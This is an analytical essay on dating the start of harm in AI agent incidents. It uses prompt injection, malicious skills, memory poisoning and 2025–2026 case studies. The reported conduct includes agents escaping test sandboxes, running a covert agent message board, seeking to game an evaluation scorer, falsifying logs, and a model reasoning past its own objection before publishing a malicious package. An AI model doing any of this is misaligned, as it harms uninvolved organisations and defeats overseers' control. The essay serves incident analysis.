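# Dating the start of harm in multi-step AI agent incidents

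## How an agent incident unfolds, and the dates it contains

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (which runs commands on a computer), a web browser or a package installer. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle email. Because an agent takes many actions and often keeps files and notes from one day to the next, the event that makes a loss possible can come weeks before the loss, and anyone dating the incident then has to decide when the harm began.

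Different professions date the start of an incident differently. Security investigators use the moment something hostile entered the system, while engineers use the agent's first wrong action. Liability law and insurance tend to use the first actual loss, and many reporting deadlines run from the moment the organisation knew about the incident. The date each rule gives is an *onset date*, and one chain of events can have four of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists when a single AI incident begins and ends as an open question for the field.

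### What an agent reads and installs

Most agents are built around a language model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes the components around the model as external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The surrounding software combines the user's request, the pages the agent has fetched and the output of its tools into one body of text, called the context window, and the model produces its next action from that text. The model cannot reliably tell whether a command came from its user or from somebody who wrote it into a web page.

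*Prompt injection* exploits this weakness. Someone plants instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agencies give the example of a phishing email whose text gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested two coding agents on 30 standard cases. OpenAI's Codex followed the planted instructions in 7 of them, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so in 5. The sample is small and newer models have come out since, so the figures show little more than that such attacks succeed often enough to plan for.

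A coding agent may also install a missing library during a task, and the agencies warn that tools and agents that load new packages this way increase exposure to untrusted code. Agents can also have *skills* installed, a newer kind of item that extends what they can do. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes the format, which has since become an open standard. A skill is a folder of instructions, and sometimes code, with a main file named SKILL.md. When the agent starts up, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill. If a later task seems to match the description, the agent reads all of SKILL.md, and it opens other files in the folder only when the task requires them. Scripts in the folder can run without their text entering the context window.

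The design saves space, but an agent can have a skill installed for weeks before it reads the instructions inside. The date of installation can therefore differ from the date the skill first changes the agent's behaviour.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, report that installing a skill typically gives it the full privileges of the user's account, with little checking or confirmation. They collected 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026, flagged 4,287 whose text or code matched known attack patterns, ran those in isolated containers and confirmed 157 as malicious. The two main strategies were code that steals credentials and instructions in the documentation that make the agent serve the attacker. The 157 make up about 0.16% of the sample, which is probably an undercount, since the containers had a 60-second time limit and a skill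 written to stay inactive for days could have passed. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a far higher figure from the technology company Cisco, of more than 800 malicious skills in a registry called ClawHub, or roughly a fifth of the skills there. Those skills were deliberately planted in one registry, so the two shares measure different things.

A skill can also reach an agent without anyone choosing it. The documentation site for the open Agent Skills format warns developers that a freshly cloned code repository can contain skills, which can silently add instructions to the agent's context.

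### Where the delay comes from

Memory, like an unread skill, is a source of delay. *Memory poisoning* means planting false or hostile content in an agent's stored memory or knowledge base, to take effect in a later session. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) divides it into a poisoning phase, which writes the content, and an exploitation phase, which retrieves it and causes the harm. The two phases usually happen in separate runs of the program.

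Researchers have reproduced the gap in experiments. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) used four sessions. A malicious instruction entered the agent's memory in the first, the next two were harmless, and the fourth gave the agent an occasion to carry the instruction out. The researchers kept the conversations separate so that only the memory store could carry the instruction between them. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store made-up facts about the user, which the assistants could retrieve and use after the source content was gone.

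Stolen credentials add a delay that doesn't involve the agent. An access token is a string of characters that lets whoever holds it use a service under the token owner's identity. An attacker who obtains one can use it within the hour or wait a month. The attacker's activity then runs under a trusted identity, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that the resulting audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection further.

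An investigator reconstructing an incident starts with the *trace*, the ordered record of an agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and tool results. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, call much the same record an activity log, and Cai and colleagues call it a trajectory log. The trace omits actions that don't go through the agent, such as an attacker's later login with a stolen token or someone's direct edit to poison a knowledge-base document. In the poisoning case, Cai and colleagues point out, only the exploitation phase is observable.

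### Incidents, near misses and precursors

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses *incident* only for events that have led to actual harm. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. These harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and harm to property, which covers a company's financial and reputational losses. An event or series of events that could plausibly lead to such harm is a *hazard*. So is a *near miss*, an event that could have led to an incident but did not.

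Other bodies define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near harm as well as alleged harm, as Sidhu and colleagues show in their comparison of definitions. A leaked token that nobody has used yet could therefore be an incident in one catalogue and a hazard in another.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events and labels whether each involved realised harm or only a demonstrated capability. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, which counts as realised harm. Researchers also showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but the registry lists this as demonstrated capability because no source documents harm to a customer. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI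 system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This share is not a failure rate, because 285 of the full 487 records came from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, and only 5 of those involved harm to anyone. Much of what the public knows about how agents go wrong therefore concerns harm that had not happened when it was recorded.

A *precursor* is an earlier event that did no damage itself but showed that the later harm was possible. It need not have helped cause that harm. People can apply the term with confidence only in hindsight, because it depends on what happened later. Suppose an agent obeys a planted instruction to send out a file, and a firewall happens to block the message. Two months later, another agent at the same company leaks real data in a similar way. The blocked message was a near miss when it happened, and the later leak makes it a precursor as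 well.

### A constructed example

The following case is hypothetical. A developer asks their company's coding agent to install a skill from a public registry. The skill works as described but also contains a hidden instruction.

| Day | Event | Onset date under which rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The coding agent installs the skill | First compromise |
| 12 | The agent follows the hidden instruction and sends out an access token | Decisive step |
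| 40 | An attacker uses the token to take customer records | First damage |
| 47 | Staff notice odd traffic | Awareness, on the earliest reading |
| 50 | Staff tie the traffic to the agent | Awareness, on a middle reading |
| 52 | Staff confirm the loss of personal data | Awareness, on the latest reading |

On Day 0 the agent loads only the skill's name and description. On Day 12 a task matches the description, so the agent reads the file and the hidden text enters its context. From then until Day 40, the company's only loss is the secrecy of a token. Under the OECD's definitions this period is a hazard, and it would have remained a near miss if someone had revoked the token on Day 39. The theft on Day 40 makes it an incident. But the OECD definition allows an incident to be a "series of events" and does not specify where in the series the harm starts.

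Ezell and colleagues treat an agent incident as the product of a chain of causes: design choices such as a missing filter, conditions such as a page with planted text, and errors in how the agent handles what it reads. The example has all of these, and a break at any point would have saved the records. A careful audit of the skill on Day 0, a refusal by the agent on Day 12, or a token that had expired by Day 40 would have been enough. Tracing the causes therefore doesn't identify a single start date either. Choosing one link as the start requires a rule, and which rule makes sense depends on what the date is for.

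The case also fits two traditions of reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) contrasts security reporting, which assumes an outside attacker and treats the system's operator as the victim, with safety reporting, which starts from harm that an AI system does to others. Here the company is the attacker's victim, and its customers have lost data through the company's own agent.

### Four candidate onset dates

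*First compromise* is the earliest event by which hostile or unauthorised content or access entered the system, which here is Day 0. This date determines the scope of the cleanup. A team that dates the incident from Day 12 may revoke the token but restore the machine from a Day 5 backup, which would reinstall the malicious skill. The *dwell time*, the interval between first compromise and detection, is 47 days if the odd traffic counts as detection.

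Blame depends on the *decisive step*, the earliest agent action whose correction would have prevented the bad outcome. In the example, that step falls on Day 12. The agent installed the skill on Day 0, and the incident would not have happened without that installation. But the developer had named the skill and asked for it, so the agent made no error of its own that day to correct. If the agent had chosen the skill itself, an analyst could fairly place the decisive step on Day 0.

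Day 12 is also open to doubt. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) models the agent as "semi-trusted", meaning that it is not malicious and faithfully executes the skill content it receives. Under this model, the agent that sent out the token was working as built, and the fault lies with the skill's publisher and whoever let the skill in. Day 12 is still useful to an engineer who wants to fix the agent, but it is easier to dispute when the aim is to decide who was at fault.

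*First damage*, the earliest actual loss to someone, falls on Day 40. Liability depends on this date because a claim for compensation ordinarily requires a loss. Day 40 is a better reading than Day 12 because the company could have replaced the secret token in minutes at almost no cost, but could not have restored its customers' privacy so easily. Day 12 is arguable here too, since the token itself has value.

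The *awareness date* is the moment an organisation knew of the incident, or the moment from which a rule treats it as having known. The organisation's deadline for reporting the incident depends on this date through the *reporting clock*, the legal period for making the report, counted from an event that the rule names. In the example, the clock could start on any of three dates, spread over five days. If a three-day clock starts on Day 47, the report is due on Day 50, when staff have only just connected the traffic to the agent and nobody has confirmed that personal data is gone. If it starts on Day 52, the report is due on Day 55.

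Many incidents contain fewer dates than this one. Kumar and colleagues count 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered, 87 of which caused real harm. In the Replit case, as reported, the agent's wrong action and the loss happened at the same moment, and nothing hostile entered the system, so a rule based on first compromise gives no date. The dates are further apart when an attacker plants something, the agent acts on it later, and the attacker uses the result later still.

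## Real cases in which installation, instruction-following and exploitation came apart

In the hypothetical case, 40 days passed between the installation of a skill and the theft of customer records. In documented incidents, the gaps range from minutes to months, and few incidents include every stage. Two incidents have public records detailed enough to date some events to the minute. In July 2025 an outsider planted a hostile prompt in Amazon's coding assistant, and in July 2026 one of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package during a security test.

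### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant available as a code editor extension. Amazon keeps the extension's source code in a public GitHub repository, where every change (a *commit*) has a timestamp. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* rebuilds the sequence of events from those timestamps and from GH Archive, a separate archive of GitHub activity that still had items that had been deleted from GitHub.

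| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July 2025, 07:52 | An account posts an angry complaint about Amazon Q |
| 13 July, 19:26 | A different account adds a backup file with nothing visibly wrong in it |
| 13 July, 20:10 | The complaining account puts a hostile prompt into that file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | The same account changes the packaging script so that the file goes into releases |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Version 1.84.0 comes out with the change in it |
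| 18 July, 23:21 | The project reverts the change |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Version 1.85.0 comes out without it |
| 23 July, 14:02 | The news site 404 Media publishes the story |

The gaps used here come from the timestamps because Zenity Labs' prose gives some intervals only roughly. For example, the revert came about 27 hours after the release, which the prose rounds to 24.

The prompt was in a public repository for four days before it appeared in a release. Developers who then installed 1.84.0 were taking a routine update from the official publisher and would have seen nothing wrong with the installation. The backup file may also have been added without malice. Zenity Labs leave open whether the account that added it belonged to a bystander whose work the attacker used as cover. If so, hostile content first entered the repository at 20:10 on 13 July, in someone else's ordinary file.

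The records date the first compromise to 13 July, but the attacker may have had access earlier. The attacker claimed to have obtained administrator credentials through a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in late June, about two weeks before. Zenity Labs searched GH Archive for June activity by the account in that repository and found none, but the search would have missed a pull request from a second account. Zenity Labs also could not establish how the 20:30 change got onto the main branch. I trust the records for the date of the hostile content, but they can't rule out earlier access.

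Someone on the project must have noticed the problem by 23:21 on 18 July, when the change was reverted. The revert had three reviewers, which Zenity Labs found unusual for that repository. Amazon may have known earlier, since a team can discuss a problem privately for hours before changing the code. The public found out four and a half days after the revert.

The other two onset dates, those of first damage and the decisive step, are missing. Zenity Labs document no machine on which the prompt did damage. The public records cover only the planting and the release. The agent that would have obeyed the prompt ran on developers' own computers, so any trace of what it did would be there.

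### The Mythos 5 package, July 2026

In the Amazon case, an attacker hoped to make an agent do harm, while in the Anthropic case the agent itself attacked organisations that had not deployed it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had searched its past test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. All three incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told each model that it had no internet access. An outside partner called Irregular had supplied the test environments, and neither it nor Anthropic knew that the environments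 were connected to the internet.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from. In its longer September assessment, Anthropic locates the events by action number in a trace of about 1,880 actions.

| Action | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 | The model reaches the real internet |
| 60–69 | It decides to publish a malicious package |
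| 81–82 | It suspects that the registry is real, then concludes that it is simulated |
| 85–560 | It looks for an email address, a phone number and money, mostly in order to register with PyPI |
| 1395–1450 | It publishes the package, and outside machines install it |
| 1456–1560 | It harvests credentials and uses them against a real company |
| 1685–1881 | It works on a further package until the session times out |

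The model published three versions, and the package ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials while installing the package, and the model used them to get into that vendor's live database.

For the vendor, first compromise came when its scanner installed the package. Anthropic's own sequence starts earlier, with a misconfigured test environment that did no harm until a model found a way out of it. The decisive step is harder to place. It could be the decision at actions 60–69, or action 82, where the model wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real-world attack and "not okay", but then reasoned its way out of the concern. Anthropic later reran the model from points near these to see what would have changed its behaviour.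 First damage is either the leak of the credentials or the entry into the database. Those two stages are within about a hundred actions of each other here, compared with 28 days apart in the hypothetical case.

#### Finding the date

Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives the date of the run, so the AI Incident Database (2026) falls back on 30 July, the day of disclosure. Outsiders found the actual date. Someone posting as Boyd in an online group that looks for traces of AI agents suggested that the package was mlflow-ui. In *Edition 14*, the reporter Hakan (2026) then checked the suggestion against PyPI's public change log. The log shows that mlflow-ui was created on 18 July 2026, at a time that converts to 11:27 UTC, and quarantined within 18 minutes. *MAL-2026-10779*, an entry in OSV, an open database of vulnerable and malicious software, also attributes mlflow-ui to Anthropic's agent.

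The security company Corgea had earlier suggested the wrong package, anthropickit, calling it a "highly plausible" match but warning that Anthropic had not confirmed it. The package's name and behaviour fitted, but OSV's *MAL-2026-5755* (2026) lists it as malicious on 14 June, about five weeks before mlflow-ui existed. Relying on that match would have dated the incident at least 34 days too early, and relying on the incident database would have dated it 12 days too late.

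The reported length of the exposure also changed. Anthropic put it at roughly one hour in July and about 90 minutes in September, then corrected the September figure the next day to less than an hour. The 18 minutes in PyPI's log fit the correction and are much shorter than the July figure. Some of the difference could come from what each source counts, since three versions were uploaded and a quarantine isn't necessarily the same event as a removal. I would use PyPI's log for the first quarantine because it was written at the time. Hakan also found 19 downloads through Python's standard installer that day, while Anthropic reported 15 systems, but one system can download a package more than once.

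Clock times for the earlier stages have to be estimated. Anthropic says each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. If Mythos 5's actions were evenly spaced, it decided to publish 7 to 24 hours before publication and had finished using the stolen credentials within about three hours of publication. The actions are unlikely to have been evenly spaced, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

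#### Who noticed

The trace recorded the model's arrival on the real internet at action 30, but apparently nobody read it at the time. Anthropic lists real-time log monitoring among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner. People or systems on PyPI's side noticed first. Anthropic credits PyPI's own security systems with removing the malware, while the Austrian newspaper Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) credits a man from Vienna with discovering it and warning about it. Both accounts can be true. PyPI (2026), reporting on two earlier attacks, explains that reports from a pool of trusted people carry extra weight and can automatically trigger a quarantine.

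Someone noticed a bad package, and PyPI took it out of circulation within 18 minutes. Anthropic took six days to learn that its model had published the package from inside a test, which it discovered only when it began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July. It had identified all three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had detected nothing. A rule based on awareness would have to specify who must be aware, and of what.

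### Test runs that went unnoticed for longer

The other incidents in Anthropic's accounts left nothing comparable in a public registry, and they took much longer to come to light.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic says that the earliest incidents date to April. The evidence suggests that the other two incidents happened in June and July, in which case the April incidents must be the Opus 4.7 runs. Anthropic identified the attack on 24 July, between 85 and 114 days later. The September assessment adds that the model deleted records.

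A second model, an internal one that Anthropic has not named, worked on its assigned target as intended until the test environment automatically shut down the target machine, which was configured to run for 24 hours. The model found the target offline at action 486. It tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica. From action 772 it was breaking into an unrelated third party's neighbouring system. At action 1238 it recognised a real company's name and stopped.

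The shutdown was scheduled and ran exactly as configured. Without it, the model might have finished the exercise on the right machine, so an engineer redesigning the test would want to know about it. But it would be odd to call the shutdown the onset of harm, because it compromised nobody and no agent carried it out. A rule that dates harm from the first compromise would skip it and start from the break-in, about 286 actions later.

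The only public clue to the date of that run is a reference in the model's reasoning text to June 2026 as the apparent real date. If that date is right, Anthropic found the incident 24 to 53 days later. The gap was longest in a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026. Anthropic missed it in the July search and found it in August, six to eight months after it happened.

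In all these cases, the trace existed from the first action, and the delay came from nobody reading it. That is much easier to repair afterwards than a missing record. In August, Anthropic could still date an event from January. A company that deletes its agents' traces after 90 days could not determine when the same event started.

### Malicious skills and poisoned memory

The figures from Liu and colleagues and from Cisco are counts of malicious skills in registries. They are good evidence that the first stage of the hypothetical case happens often, but they don't measure how long the later stages take, even though malicious skills should supply the clearest examples of delay. Running a skill in an isolated container shows what it can do, but it involves no victim, so there is no installation date to compare with a date of loss.

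Memory poisoning is the extreme case because the poisoning, which is the first of two phases, may leave no record in the application. Cai and colleagues work through an example with GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent that researches a question and writes up the answer. A user reports that one write-up contains false information while the others are fine. There are three possible causes: the model made something up, somebody tampered with a web page, or somebody poisoned the knowledge base. The analyst can rule out the first two from the agent's log. But the excerpt that Cai and colleagues print covers only 20 seconds of one evening in September 2025, and the poisoning could have happened at any time before that.

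They next look for what they call the compromise entry point, the function call that first brought the malicious content into the application. The source code had 1,895 candidate calls. Matching the log against the code left 1,518, which would have taken hours to check by hand. Their tool, Origin, narrowed the search to the correct call in each of eight attacks across five applications. They claim this only for applications whose code fixes the order of steps in advance, not for agents that choose their own next action.

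Cai and colleagues identify an entry point by the name of the call, the source file and the line number, which locate it in the code. If the application also logged what the call loaded, an administrator can find the poisoned document and remove it. But the call ran during the exploitation phase, when the agent fetched the document, so the date of the poisoning has to come from another source, such as the document store's edit history, if anybody kept one. An investigator can therefore identify the entry point correctly without knowing how long ago the compromise began.

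This also limits what we can learn from the experiments on delayed instructions. Researchers who plant an instruction in one session and trigger it three sessions later choose the interval themselves, so their experiments show that a gap is possible but not how long real attackers wait. Victims of a poisoning they didn't notice would have difficulty measuring that delay.

### The gaps compared

For comparison, the table includes one attack that had nothing to do with an agent's behaviour. It illustrates why the length of a gap is a poor guide to the amount of harm done in it. In early 2026 someone uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular Python library for connecting programs to language models, and PyPI published the stage times. People install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of those installs fetch the newest version. At that rate, the two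 and a half hours before quarantine were long enough for 100,000 or more installs of the malicious versions. The mlflow-ui package had 19 downloads in a window about an eighth as long, because hardly anybody was looking for a package of that name.

| Case | Interval | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Hostile prompt committed to release | 4 days |
| Amazon Q | Release to revert | 27 hours |
| Amazon Q | Release to clean version | 31 hours |
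| Amazon Q | Revert to press report | 4.6 days |
| Mythos 5 | Decision to publish to publication | 7–24 hours (estimate) |
| Mythos 5 | Publication to last use of stolen credentials | Up to 3 hours (estimate) |
| Mythos 5 | Publication to quarantine | 18 minutes |
| Mythos 5 | Publication to identification by Anthropic | 6 days |
| Mythos 5 | Publication to notice to affected organisations | 9 days |
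| Internal research model | Attack to identification | 24–53 days (if the run was in June) |
| Opus 4.7 | First attack to identification | 85–114 days |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Attack to identification | 6–8 months |
| LiteLLM | Upload to first report | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| LiteLLM | Upload to quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Poisoned memory | Poisoning to exploitation | Unknown, with no upper limit |

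Averaging these figures would give a misleading typical delay, because the cases are public only because someone kept a good record and published it or left it open to inspection. GitHub and PyPI timestamp everything, and Anthropic had complete transcripts and chose to search them. An incident would be missing from the table if the company kept its logs only briefly or never told anybody, and such incidents plausibly have the longest gaps.

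The four Anthropic cases also can't be treated as independent observations of how agents behave at work. One partner built all four tests, the model in each was instructed to attack something, and the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. The cases do show that a well-resourced developer with a full trace can take months to notice an incident, but not how often this happens.

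None of the cases contains the whole chain from the hypothetical example, in which an agent installs something and later obeys it, and a thief profits later still. In the Amazon Q case, an instruction was planted and released, but there is no documented instance of an agent obeying it. The Mythos 5 case involved installation and theft, but the agent was on the attacking side and nobody had planted an instruction for it. In the worked example of memory poisoning, the agent obeys a planted instruction, but the planting is undated. The public evidence supports each link separately, but the full sequence, with weeks between the links, is still an inference.

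## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 and its competing start dates

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face. The incident led Anthropic to search its own past test runs, and it has the fullest public record of any agent incident. OpenAI and Hugging Face both published timelines, two outside research groups analysed more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, and many of the events are timed to the minute. The accounts largely agree about what happened in July, but their start dates range from 20 April to 11 July.

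Most of the detail comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Hugging Face had published a short notice on 16 July and a long technical timeline later that month. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary.

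### From a blocked task to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each worked in its own container without direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted internally and many of them shared. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

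The earlier history begins with tasks that agents could not finish. On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed files from the internet. It tried to get online through the package server and failed, but the attempt left a file on the server. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the server, partly by using information from the board.

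OpenAI began training the research model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. The new model could access the same server and benefit from the messages on it. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the server, and late on 4 July their activity overloaded it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Within a day, agents had found another way onto the internet and were setting up a new message board.

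ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and several guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful material. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR, which had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted clues about the automated scorer, because they had already worked out how to produce the answers and worried that the scorer would reject them.

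| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | An agent writes a file to the package server, the earliest such write that OpenAI has confirmed |
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the server and fails |
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent posts the first message to other agents |
| 13 May | An agent uses a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file |
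| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet through the server for the first time |
| 26 May, 20:04 | Agents in an unrelated workload write a file to Hugging Face with a user's credential |
| 11 June | OpenAI starts training the research model |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and OpenAI lets the run continue |
| 4 July, late | The server fails |
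| 5 July, 19:50 | OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 6 July, 01:16 | The rebuilt server comes online |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain internet access |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents start a new message board |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents run code in an application that a customer hosts on Modal, a cloud computing service |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent shares 14 working Hugging Face user credentials on the board |
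| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face production system discloses internal data to an agent |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face production system |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
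| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | The two companies find that they are investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in it |

By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as Schneier quotes it, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

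Fortune (2026) reported in July that Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 attacker actions, most of which failed. METR counted agents instead and found that roughly 1,200 used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so METR estimated the times in between and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. About 7% of the transcripts also contain entries that the agents had falsified. The times in the table come from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's logs, which are a better basis for measuring intervals than METR's estimates.

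### Where each account starts

The last column below shows the time from each candidate start to OpenAI's alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The figure is in whole days where a source gives only a date.

| Candidate start | Event | Who starts there | Days before the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April, 07:59 | First file on the package server | OpenAI's event table | 90 |
| 7 May | Start of a training run | OpenAI's Black Hat talk | 73 |
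| 8 May | Agent with an impossible task | OpenAI's narrative of earlier activity | 72 |
| 26 May, 18:24 | First internet access through the server | None of these accounts | 54 |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Administrator access to the server | The scope OpenAI set for METR | 23 |
| 7 July | Launch of the evaluation runs | METR | 12 |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Renewed internet access | OpenAI's narrative of the incident | 11.5 |
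| 9 July, 02:28 | First recovered attacker action | Hugging Face's timeline | 10.4 |
| 11 July, 04:38 | First disclosure of Hugging Face data | Hugging Face's co-founder (by date only) | 8.3 |

#### OpenAI's dates

OpenAI's report gives two start dates for the earlier activity. The event table at the end starts on 20 April and the narrative starts on 8 May, and neither includes the other's start date. The April entry records the earliest write that OpenAI could confirm in one copy of the server. It shows that an agent was using the server in an unintended way, but the report states no link between that write and the message board. The narrative explains where the board came from, so it naturally starts with the agent that had the impossible task. A third date, 7 May, also depends on which event is chosen as the start. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's speakers at Black Hat traced the breach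 to that day, and Willison's timeline shows that the training run began then.

OpenAI's account of the incident proper starts on 8 July, for a good technical reason. OpenAI had rebuilt the server and closed the routes that agents had used in June, so the access they had on 26 June did not carry over and they needed a new weakness to get out.

But what the research model had learned did carry over. OpenAI says that it trained these agents while the unintended message board and internet access existed, and that on 8 July the agents found a new way to do the same things. Starting on 8 July is suitable for explaining which weakness let the agents out, but too late for explaining why they looked for one.

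The choice of start date also determines what counts as part of the incident. If the incident started on 8 July, all the warnings OpenAI received in May, June and early July become background, and the report lists them under "Relevant Activity Prior to Incident". OpenAI published these warnings, so it can't be accused of using the date to hide them. But the incident went unnoticed for 11.5 days counting from one start date and 54 from another, and the difference matters to a company that state attorneys general are investigating. Alabama's attorney general had already sent OpenAI a subpoena when the report came out, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

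#### METR's dates

OpenAI also set the period that METR would examine, from 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. METR could not check the claim about 26 June within the terms of its investigation.

In practice METR started later, with the evaluation runs launched from 7 July, and almost all the transcripts it reviewed date from then on. That start suits METR's questions, which were mostly about how the agents reasoned and worked together. An agent's reasoning belongs to a particular run, so there is none to read before the run launches. Elsewhere METR says OpenAI started the experiments on 8 July, but 7 July fits better with OpenAI's log, which shows agents on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July.

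#### Hugging Face's dates

Hugging Face had no records from inside OpenAI. While stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the application on Modal that the agents had taken over and used as a base. Those logs run from 9 July at 02:28 to 13 July at 14:14. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers the same period, so its start date is when the retrieved logs begin.

The log's first entry is also about six hours earlier than the time OpenAI gives for the first code execution in that application. The two times may refer to different events, because Hugging Face matched the log to shell commands and to submissions that agents made to the evaluation, and an agent could have sent a submission before it could run its own code.

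Hugging Face's own account places the break-in around 11 July, which rules out Fortune's August report that the agents entered the company's servers on 9 July. Hugging Face's timeline opens by describing "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", a line skybrian quoted on a discussion site in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Counting back two and a half days from the last recovered action gives the early hours of 11 July, close to OpenAI's time of 04:38 for the first disclosure of data. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also dated the intrusion to 11–13 July, in a Reuters story quoted in Security Affairs' *Reuters*.

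Hugging Face and METR date the start of the incident about as early as their evidence allows. OpenAI had records going back to April but dated the start to July, so only OpenAI's date reflects a judgement about which events belong to the same incident.

#### Whose loss comes first

The first disclosure of Hugging Face's data is a strong candidate for first damage only if Hugging Face is the victim in question. The customer on Modal lost control of its application on 9 July, almost two days earlier, and OpenAI lost the use of its package server on 4 July. All three losses came from agents taking the same test, but each victim's claim would run from a different day.

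Hugging Face users whose credentials the agents used could point to a much earlier date. CNA's *Exclusive-OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) carried a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked user accounts and probed the site as early as May. *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), from the Chinese news agency 财联社, relays a finding by Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, that agents had broken into two accounts on 13 May and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. The researchers thought this looked like a search for a way in, but saw no evidence that it had succeeded. OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the events of 13 May. That report describes an agent using only one Hugging Face user's credential that day, and it doesn't mention malformed files.

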